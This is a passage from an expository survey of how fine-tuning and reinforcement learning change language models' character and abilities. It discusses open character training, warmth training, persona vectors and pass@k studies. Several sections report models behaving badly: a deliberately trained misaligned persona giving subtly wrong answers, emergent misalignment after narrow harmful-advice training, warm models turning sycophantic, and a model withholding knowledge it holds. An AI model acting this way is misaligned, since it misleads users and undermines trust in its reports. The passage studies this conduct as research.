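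A harsher criticism is that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so insecure code should suggest an author who is careless but means no harm. If a language model trained on such code had stayed harmless, supporters could have counted that as a success too. The critic wants supporters to make surprising predictions in advance.

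Defenders reply that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that lets every user of the computer read and change a file. Bayes's rule shows why such details matter. Suppose one author in a thousand is malicious and the rest are careless. Examples that both kinds of author are equally likely to write don't change those odds, however many there are. But if a malicious author is twice as likely to write each example, ten independent examples multiply the odds of malice by 1,024, which makes the two kinds of author about equally probable.

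So the theory can make definite predictions, but only for someone who knows what the pre-training data suggest about people who write such code. Usually nobody has measured this beforehand, so it is easy to choose an assumption afterwards that fits the result. The critic admits that the bird-name result is harder to explain away, because few people today use nineteenth-century names for birds.

### How to train a character

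AI companies train their assistants' characters but don't publish the full method. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version. They trained each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and a deliberately harmful one.

The researchers first wrote a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona, for instance, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. The misaligned persona offers advice that seems helpful but may mislead or cause harm.

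Maiya and colleagues next collected preference data. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the student model being trained answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Some prompts came from LIMA, and others were new ones designed to bring out the persona's traits. The researchers then trained the student with direct preference optimisation (β = 0.1), treating the teacher's answers as preferred to the student's.

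In the last stage, the partly trained model generated data about itself. It produced 10,000 responses to ten reflective prompts, one of which asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. In the nonchalant Llama's biography, its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 conversations with itself, playing the same persona on both sides. In one of them, two sarcastic speakers analysed in great detail the process of watching paint dry. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 transcripts.

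Only the stage that trains on the teacher's answers could give the student facts or methods it lacks. Every detail in the self-generated transcripts comes from what the network already associates with such a character.

### How far the new character reaches

Maiya and colleagues measured a model's personality from its responses, because asking a model about its personality is unreliable. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model read the response and judged which trait it showed. From 25,000 such judgements, they calculated an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, for each of about 150 traits.

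Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After each model was trained with the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87. Training also suppressed traits opposed to those in the constitutions, even though the constitutions described only the desired behaviour. The persona selection model would predict this, because a character's traits come as a set.

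The trained characters were also more persistent than those produced by a prompt. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and respond naturally, using eight different wordings, and then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the persona. Prompted models often reverted to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did so poorly in Qwen, and full character training preserved it best on average.

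In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the tuned model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score for recognising the persona, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after the preference stage alone, and between 0.86 and 0.95 when the model was also trained on self-generated data.

Steered responses tended to be exaggerated. When asked if vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, a Llama model steered towards sarcasm produced a rant in capital letters that turned into a very long chain of hyphenated words. The character-trained version mocked the question in readable sentences. A judge model found the trained responses more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on which model was trained. The trained responses also had a large advantage over prompted ones for Llama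 and Qwen, but a small one for Gemma, where they were judged more coherent in 57% of comparisons.

The coherence scores call for some caution because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which also supplied the preferred answers in training. It may give higher scores to responses that resemble its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity and recommend checking the results with human raters.

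### Checking the claim about ability

*Open Character Training* reports "little to no effect" on general abilities. Maiya and colleagues tested three of the personas: the loving one, the misaligned one, and the flourishing one, which tells hard truths and puts humanity's interests first. Some of the results are below, as percentages.

| Model and test | Before | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
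|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama, ARC Challenge | 59.2 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
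| Gemma, HellaSwag | 50.1 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 53.8 |

MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and ARC Challenge covers school science. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a sentence refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. All the tests are multiple-choice. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, so it doesn't write one.

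For the two benign personas, the claim holds up reasonably well on MMLU. Llama's losses of 2.1 and 3.3 points are no larger than the standard error of each score, and Qwen's scores barely moved. But Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, where the standard error is only 1.2, and gained more than 10 on WinoGrande. Gemma gained 5 to 6 points on HellaSwag. These changes are too large to be noise, so "little to no effect" fits only some of the tests.

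The characters themselves probably didn't cause Qwen's changes. The flourishing persona, whose constitution demands candour, lost almost as much truthfulness as the loving one, so a desire to comfort people probably doesn't explain the loss. WinoGrande scores rose under all three personas, though being a saboteur shouldn't help a model work out what a pronoun refers to. Something common to all three training runs seems a more likely cause, such as the teacher's style of answering or the extra training itself.

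The starting models limit what the experiment can show about imitation. All three had already been instruction-tuned, so Maiya and colleagues were replacing one assistant persona with another, not giving a character to a model trained only to imitate people. The models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger ones might separate character from knowledge more cleanly, or express a harmful character more skilfully.

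### When warmth costs accuracy

A gentler change of character can also lower accuracy when a model answers in its own words. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five instruction-tuned models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. According to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they made the training data by having GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations as if a close and supportive friend were speaking, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged.

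After fine-tuning on these responses, the models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on resisting conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after controlling for differences between tasks and models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these task averages. When asked if vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama 70B said it was so glad the user had asked, and then said that many products can contain it.

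The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. A person might also soften the truth for an unhappy friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues expected the models to have learned this association from human writing. Preference tuning is another possible source, since raters may have rewarded warmth over accuracy. One could separate the two by giving the same warmth training to base models that have had no preference tuning.

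To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

A system prompt asking for warmth caused similar losses in accuracy, though they were smaller and less consistent. This suggests that the original models could already give warm, less accurate answers, and that fine-tuning made them do so usually. The earlier example of careful and careless answers is similar, except that there the careful answers were preferred.

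How the training data is made may also matter. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in how often warm models refused harmful requests, but a model can refuse a plain request and still give in to a disguised one. Cheung and Yang ask whether this weakness comes from empathy itself or from the training examples. They instead rewrite the users' messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies. These examples show how to stay kind without giving in, which ordinary friendly conversations rarely require.

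### Changing character without changing weights

Steering and learned prompts can show which changes of character a network was already able to make. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares activations from responses that show the trait with activations from responses that don't:

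*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

To steer the model as it runs, researchers add α*v* to *h*, the list of numbers at some layer of the network. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one suppresses it.

Marks and colleagues report that system prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning data all shift activations along the same persona vectors. If prompts and fine-tuning change the same internal quantity, fine-tuning is probably selecting a character that the network could already simulate. Researchers have also found evidence, even in base models, of an axis that separates assistant-like characters from others.

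Maiya and colleagues cite two studies, including Chen's, in which scores on tests of general ability, such as MMLU, fell as researchers increased the steering strength. As the hyphenated rant about vaccines suggests, a large enough addition could push the activations to values that rarely occurred in training, which the later layers may then handle badly. But steering doesn't change the weights, and setting α back to zero restores the original scores, so a low score under steering isn't evidence that the network has lost any ability.

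In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) changed the personality of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without changing its weights. They learned a list of 128 numbers from a person's posts, which a small added network turns into 24 vectors placed in front of the prompt. They then asked the model about everyday situations, such as a cancelled plan, and used a scorer trained on human posts to infer a personality type from its answers.

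For people the system hadn't seen in training, the scorer did well on one dataset, in which forum users had listed their own personality types. Given two people on opposite sides of a trait, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, and 78% when the questions were designed to reveal personality. With another person's numbers, the result was close to chance. On two other datasets, which measured personality differently, all the methods did poorly. The results show that a frozen model can express some differences between individuals, as the chess system with 32 numbers per player did. Because Cho and Cheong tested resemblance and not ability, their results leave open whether the model also takes on what those individuals know.

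### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying case because nobody asks for the new character. Researchers have since produced it by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models give misaligned answers fairly rarely, though much more often than before the training. Several studies from 2026 examine how robust the effect is and whether a single change of character explains it.

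Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment while repeatedly training models towards misaligned and aligned behaviour, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. When they controlled for response length, they also lost most of the apparent recovery behind earlier suggestions that a little good training could quickly reverse the damage. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be real but less reliable than the first reports implied. If changing the length of the examples changes the result, the network is responding to more than what the examples imply about someone's morals.

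The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before the narrow training. These activations could predict how well aligned the model's answers to the same questions would be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on associations already in the network better than the idea that the model swaps one character for another and then behaves equally badly everywhere.

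Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models after training on 13 datasets, and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. So "the misaligned persona" may be several personas, or a looser collection of bad habits. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most influential attention heads were in the same locations after every fine-tune it examined. Different fine-tunes could share some parts and still produce different behaviour.

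Domingues and colleagues also warn that a loss of ability can look like bad character in tests of emergent misalignment. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug might be simulating someone malicious, or it might have lost the ability to give the right dose. They therefore measured ability, coherence and refusals alongside misbehaviour, and compared each model with one trained on matching harmless data.

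### Telling a lost ability from a withheld one

The misaligned Llama in *Open Character Training* raises the same problem. Its MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues point out that this may be by design, since the constitution prescribes subtly wrong information and many of the training answers contained it. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model lost some of its knowledge or retains it and favours wrong answers.

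A rough calculation shows how well both explanations fit. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest should score

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

The original score of 67.4% corresponds to knowing about 57% of the answers. If the misaligned model had lost knowledge and was guessing honestly, its score of 53.9% would mean that it now knew about 39%. But it would also get that score if it still knew all 57% and gave a wrong answer to about a quarter of those questions.

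The misaligned Llama's mistakes could help to separate these possibilities. A model that has forgotten the answers can do no worse than chance on average, but a model that retains them can score lower by avoiding them. Forgetting would therefore be a poor explanation if the misaligned Llama scored well below chance, which is 25%, on some identifiable group of questions that the original nearly always got right. The published average covers all the questions and is far above 25%, so it can't settle this.

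The misaligned Qwen lost only 0.6 points on MMLU but 19 on TruthfulQA, whose questions have tempting false answers. A model that had lost much of its general knowledge should have done much worse on both. Qwen appears to have kept its knowledge but started choosing plausible falsehoods, as its constitution instructs. Llama lost points on more tests, so some real damage is harder to rule out. The same constitution can evidently affect different models in different ways.

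The most direct test is to try to recover the correct answers. Researchers could tell the misaligned model to answer as an honest examiner would, or fine-tune it briefly on correct answers to a few hundred questions and then test it on others. If accuracy recovered on questions that weren't in the new training data, the knowledge must still have been in the network. Retraining only the final layer of a chess model similarly showed that it had recognised good moves while imitating weak players. Failure would be less conclusive, because a stronger prompt or a better method might still succeed. Maiya and colleagues showed that their trained characters resist instructions to break character, so an honest-examiner prompt could easily fail even if the model had lost no knowledge.

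The warm models look more like a case of withheld ability, because they did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school maths problems, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while the tests on which the warm models did worse required written answers, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also sampled those answers at a temperature of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for MMLU and maths, and a higher temperature gives wrong answers more chance to appear. Asking the same trivia and medical questions in an exam format at a low temperature would be a cleaner comparison.

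A network can withhold information even when the assistant it simulates is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the assistant to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who pretends not to know, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say he doesn't know. In both cases the network has the information and the user doesn't get it, but a method that looks for signs of deception might detect only the first.

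### Whether any of the models became more able

None of these studies showed that changing a model's character gave it an ability the starting model lacked, though a few scores rose. The largest gains from character training were about 10 points for Qwen on WinoGrande and 5 to 6 for Gemma on HellaSwag. Both tests measure things an ordinary adult can do. Comparing these scores with those of the base models, before any instruction tuning, would help explain the gains. If base Qwen already scored around 70% on WinoGrande, the character training would only have restored performance that earlier tuning had suppressed.

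The cold version of Llama 70B is the best example of a change in manner that improved accuracy. Its training data were existing chatbot responses with the warmth removed, so they contained little that could have taught it medicine or history. Its more direct manner probably made it less likely to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. A user would notice the improvement, but it almost certainly relied on knowledge the model already had.

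Character training could also improve a model's problem solving. The teacher in *Open Character Training* could have passed on new methods of solving problems if the prompts had required them, and a constitution that emphasized patience might lead a model to check its work more often. To test for a new ability, researchers would need to draw many answers from both the starting model and the tuned one, on problems hard enough that most attempts fail. The published comparisons instead score one written answer per question or compare the probabilities of listed options.

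## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Unlike preference tuning and character training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only correct answers, so a model can earn the reward with a method that nobody demonstrated and no rater would have chosen. If any kind of fine-tuning adds abilities instead of selecting among existing ones, it is probably this one.

The reward still depends on the model's own attempts. In GRPO, which compares the attempts in a small group with one another, the score of attempt *i* is

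*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct, it gets an *A* of about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model would have to learn from these problems to solve more than it could before.

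### Better first attempts, the same solutions

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training, giving both an increasing number of attempts at each problem. According to Qu's summary, the tuned models did much better with one attempt (pass@1), but their advantage often disappeared with many attempts (large *k*), because the base models found many of the same solutions given enough attempts. Cai and colleagues add that tuned models sometimes did worse than their base models. On this evidence, the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

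A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at large *k*. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, while the tuned model always solves one and never solves the other. The tuned model's average pass@1 is 50%, five times the base model's. But its score stays at 50% however many attempts it makes, while the base model's score rises with more attempts and exceeds 50% at seven.

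In another 2025 study, Rosie Zhao and colleagues varied the pre-training data. According to Qu, they found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's output on patterns from those data, so which behaviour it strengthened depended on the data.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) on every problem, so an ideal learner would become more likely to solve each one. Any loss of coverage must therefore come from how real training works, with few attempts per problem and one set of weights for all of them. For example, if most geometry problems in the training set can be solved with coordinates, training will favour coordinates everywhere, including on the few problems that need an unusual construction. The base model might have tried that construction once in fifty attempts,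 and the tuned model might almost never try it.

### Shopping and calling tools

Maths and code are common in pre-training data, so it isn't surprising that base models already contain many solutions to such problems. Agent tasks, in which a model uses software over several steps, are much rarer. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues therefore expected agent tasks to be a harder test for the idea that post-training only sharpens what the base model can already do.

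They compared 14 base models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families with their post-trained versions. The models ranged from about 3 billion to 35 billion parameters. Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks. The first is a set of 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, in which a model calls software functions and a program checks the resulting state of the system. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated shop and must buy a product that matches all of a customer's requirements. ACEBench tests tool use more broadly, with 770 tasks in the version used here.

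The largest Gemma model shows the trade-off most clearly. On WebShop, the base version bought the right product in about 18% of attempts and the tuned version in about 40%. But the base version moved ahead after about three attempts per task, and with 128 attempts it succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks, compared with 56.0% for the tuned version. Of all the tasks, 33.0% were solved only by the base version and 1.4% only by the tuned version.

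The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in all, some or none of 128 attempts, before and after post-training.

| Model and benchmark | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 0.0 → 26.0 | 87.6 → 30.0 | 12.4 → 44.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, BFCL | 0.0 → 74.0 | 90.5 → 9.5 | 9.5 → 16.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, BFCL | 0.0 → 60.5 | 47.0 → 13.5 | 53.0 → 26.0 |
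| Ministral-3-3B, BFCL | 0.0 → 4.5 | 24.0 → 57.0 | 76.0 → 38.5 |

For the larger models, post-training moved tasks out of the middle column in both directions. The gain in reliability is valuable, since a user who gets one attempt would much rather have a model that succeeds every time on 74% of tasks than one that usually fails on almost all of them. But the same training also increased the number of tasks that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma never solved.

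The smallest models mostly gained coverage. On BFCL, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral solved 24.0% of tasks at least once before post-training and 61.5% after. Oh and colleagues attribute such gains largely to basic skills the small base models lacked, such as writing a function call in a valid format. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the largest base model in each family overtook its tuned version at about 22 attempts, while the smallest base models never caught up.

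### What the sharpening tax measures

Oh and colleagues summarise these curves in a single number. For a budget of *K* attempts, they first add up how far each smaller budget falls short of the full one:

*A*(*K*) = Σ (pass@*K* − pass@*k*), for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1

They then divide by the largest value this sum could take given how often the first attempt fails:

*S*(*K*) = *A*(*K*) / ((*K* − 1)(1 − pass@1))

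The sharpening tax is the base model's *S* minus the tuned model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

This doesn't mean that post-training reduced coverage in 36 cases, because *S* measures how much a model benefits from retries and gives more weight to late successes. If, after a failed first attempt, a tuned model always succeeds on its second and a base model always on its 128th, the tuned model's *S* is 1/127 and the base model's is 1. The tax is then 0.99, even though both models eventually solve every problem. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines lost coverage with faster success.

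Gemma-4-12B on BFCL is a real example of this. Post-training raised the share of tasks it solved at least once from 47.0% to 74.0%, yet its tax was positive, at 0.075. In 26 of the 42 cases, the base model solved more tasks in 128 attempts than the tuned model did. Judged by the published 95% confidence intervals, the base model was clearly ahead in 18 cases and the tuned model in 13, while the other 11 showed no clear difference. Losing coverage is therefore common after post-training, especially in large models, but far from universal.

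The tax estimated from eight attempts on half of the tasks predicted the tax at 32 attempts on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Developers could therefore use a small test to check whether a tuned model gains much less from repeated sampling than its base model.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Oh and colleagues gave the base models a harness, a small program that describes the available tools in plain text, explains how to call one, and stops the model before it invents the tool's reply. The harness contains no solved tasks. Six of the eight base models tested without it solved nothing on BFCL, because they didn't produce calls that the benchmark could read.

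A harness is a reasonable way to find out what a base model can do, just as a page of instructions was reasonable in the experiments on assistants. But it could bias the comparison, because the tuned models used each benchmark's standard set-up instead. Another test suggests that this difference doesn't explain the result for the largest Gemma on WebShop. With the harness on both versions and 32 attempts, the base model solved 78.4% of tasks and the tuned one 54.4%. On BFCL, the harness cut the tuned model's score from 83.0% to 21.5%, so the standard set-up was the fairer choice there.

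The researchers also turned off the tuned models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before acting. They argue that long reasoning would give the tuned models extra computation on every attempt, which the comparison wouldn't account for because it counts only attempts. But post-training may have taught these models to perform best in that mode. When the researchers turned it on for the largest Gemma and Qwen3.5 models on BFCL, coverage improved, though the base models still caught up at large *k*. They didn't report the same check for WebShop, where the largest Gemma lost the most coverage.

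A more serious problem here is that the developers haven't fully disclosed how they post-trained the 14 models. They may have combined instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in unknown proportions, and all three can reduce variety. The comparison is strong evidence about current post-training practice, but it can't show how much of the lost coverage came from rewarding correct answers.

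A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues isolates that step. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on two simple games. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of slippery ice. The table gives the percentage of 64 new tasks solved, averaged over five training runs. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

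| Game and measure | Starting model | PPO | PPO with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, pass@1 | 20.7 | 46.5 | 61.1 |
| Sokoban, pass@128 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 69.7 |
| FrozenLake, pass@1 | 26.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| FrozenLake, pass@128 | 89.1 | 74.1 | 80.0 |

Ordinary PPO greatly improved first-attempt accuracy but reduced coverage, so this kind of training can cause a loss of coverage on its own. The last column shows a method that estimates how often the model currently solves each training problem, then samples at a higher temperature on problems it keeps failing and at a lower one on problems it has mastered. This recovered some of the coverage without lowering first-attempt accuracy. The confidence intervals for the two training methods overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result fits the earlier argument that the objective doesn't require the loss of coverage.

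Raising the temperature only after training works less well. When the researchers did this for the largest tuned model in each family, coverage usually improved, but first-attempt accuracy didn't and sometimes dropped. Results for the tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma barely changed. Some solutions had apparently become so unlikely that making the output somewhat more random didn't recover them.

### Evidence that training can add solutions

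Other experiments have found improvements at both small and large *k*. Oh and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for unusually long, as evidence that enough training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. More training gives rare successes more chances to occur and build on one another.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test, which Qu describes. They taught models individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but withheld combinations such as *f*(*g*(*x*)). For instance, if *g* doubles every letter and *f* reverses the string, *f*(*g*(ab)) is bbaa. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine functions they knew separately, and the skill transferred to new settings. Because the researchers controlled the training on these functions, they could rule out that the models had memorised the combinations.

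When reinforcement learning begins may also matter. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied it directly to checkpoints saved during pre-training. By Qu's account, this could improve both pass@1 and results at larger *k*, even fairly early in pre-training. When they fine-tuned on worked examples first, reinforcement learning then tended to sharpen the model instead. The usual order of training might therefore cause some of the narrowing that people attribute to the reward. This seems at odds with Raghavendra's argument that reinforcement learning works more efficiently after instruction tuning, but both could be right if worked examples help a model earn rewards sooner while also discouraging approaches it would need later.

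### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues worked on the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem and recorded when the first correct one appeared. They chose ten problems that the model needed more than 32 attempts to solve, and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these twenty problems. The researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on the solutions, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

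The models were tested on two years of AIME problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Averaged over models and tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the total number of test problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 problems they had previously missed, so they must also have failed 38 they had previously solved.

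Ordinary reinforcement learning affected the models very differently, which the average does not show. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4% but raised all three of Qwen3-8B's scores, including an increase from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. On that test and MATH500, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with ordinary reinforcement learning than with the curriculum. Even within this one experiment, then, reinforcement learning did not consistently narrow coverage.

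There are two reasons to be cautious about the study's results. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point change is three problems. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. The test settings may have prevented it from finishing its answers, in which case some of the improvement could come from learning to work within those settings.

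The model had the teacher's solutions to learn from as well as the reward for correct answers. About 60 solutions over three rounds can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, but they can demonstrate a method that the model then practises. Clay and colleagues did much the same with a single competition problem when they supplied the derivation first. Both results suggest that a small amount of outside information can make a reward effective where it previously had nothing to reinforce, but they don't show that the model would have discovered the method from the reward alone.

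### Recovering from mistakes

Some results from agent training also conflict with the sharpening account. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained on four benchmarks, including BFCL and FrozenLake, stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. It uses a measure from Zhai and colleagues (2026) that varies both the number of attempts and the number of turns allowed in each.

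With eight attempts per task, the trained agents had a large advantage when they could take many turns. Their advantage shrank when the turn limit was tight, and on some tasks it reversed.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared single actions by Qwen3-4B before and after training, starting both versions from the same situation. The trained version chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in a programming task. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did so in 65.7% and 67.3%. It also finished more tasks from those positions. In FrozenLake, it succeeded 51.3% of the time, against 38.6% before training. Training made the agent better at recovering from mistakes without generally improving its next move.

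This suggests how an agent could go beyond its starting model's coverage without any single action being new. On a set of command-line tasks, the starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions only somewhat lower probability than its own. But small differences multiply over a long task. The trained agent assigned its own successful runs about e²²⁸ times the probability that the starting model did. This figure exaggerates the difference in ability, because it includes the exact wording of the agent's reasoning, and the starting model could have succeeded with different wording. Still, a model that can produce each step may have almost no chance of producing thirty correct steps in a row.

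The FrozenLake results of Zhu and colleagues seem to contradict those of Oh and colleagues, whose trained models lost coverage in the same game. One difference is that Oh and colleagues allowed at most five turns, with up to two actions in each. If training mainly helps models recover from mistakes, such a tight limit would hide much of the benefit. The two groups also used different starting models and training settings, so running one group's trained agents under the other's turn limit would help show whether the limit matters. Qwen3-4B had already gone through post-training, so exceeding its coverage isn't the same as exceeding a base model's.

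### Three starting points for training

Qu argues that these disagreements arise because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. Qu proposes distinguishing three cases using two measurements made before training. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each step when told which step to take.

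In the amplification case, the model can perform each step and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent, so pass@1 rises a lot and pass@*k* at large *k* rises little. In the composition-limited case, the model can perform each step but rarely or never puts the steps together. Training can expand coverage if at least a few attempts succeed. In the acquisition-limited case, there is at least one step the model cannot perform, so it must be trained on new data before a reward can help.

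The string-rotation experiment described earlier was designed to test this. Qu trained some models on both operations separately, trained others on rotation alone, and gave a third group a few hundred examples that mixed the two. All then received the same reinforcement learning. These are the percentages for Qwen3-1.7B on mixed problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@64 |
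|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both separately, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Both separately, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

The same training algorithm had different effects depending on the starting model. The model that could perform only rotation and the model that could perform both operations separately learned nothing from the reward, because neither ever produced a complete solution. After a hundred mixed examples, the second model succeeded often enough to learn from the reward, and its coverage then more than doubled. With 300 examples, it already solved most problems within 64 attempts, so the reward mainly sharpened it, and most of the remaining gain was in pass@1.

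This framework explains much of the conflicting evidence. Large base models that already solve most tasks within 128 attempts are close to the amplification case, and Oh and colleagues found most of the lost coverage in these models. The models in Yuan and colleagues' study could apply each function but not combine them. A small base model that can't write a valid function call is missing a step that post-training can supply through worked examples as well as rewards. The framework explains less well why coverage falls, since making successful answers more frequent needn't eliminate rare ones.

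The second row of the table is a problem for the framework's second measurement. After the 300 mixed examples, the model in that row still scored 0% on the addition alone, yet it could use addition within a longer sequence. A test of separate steps can therefore miss a skill that the model has. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the steps improves on predictions from the rate of complete solutions alone. The experiments are also small and synthetic, with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, two string operations and a program that checks every step. A real proof or programming task can be divided into steps in many ways, and nobody has shown that the three cases can be told apart reliably in such tasks.

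### Lucky guesses and missing answers

Much of this evidence relies on pass@*k*, and researchers disagree about what a high score at large *k* means. A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning or by luck, and more attempts make a lucky answer more likely. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, and their guesses may be much better or much worse than this.

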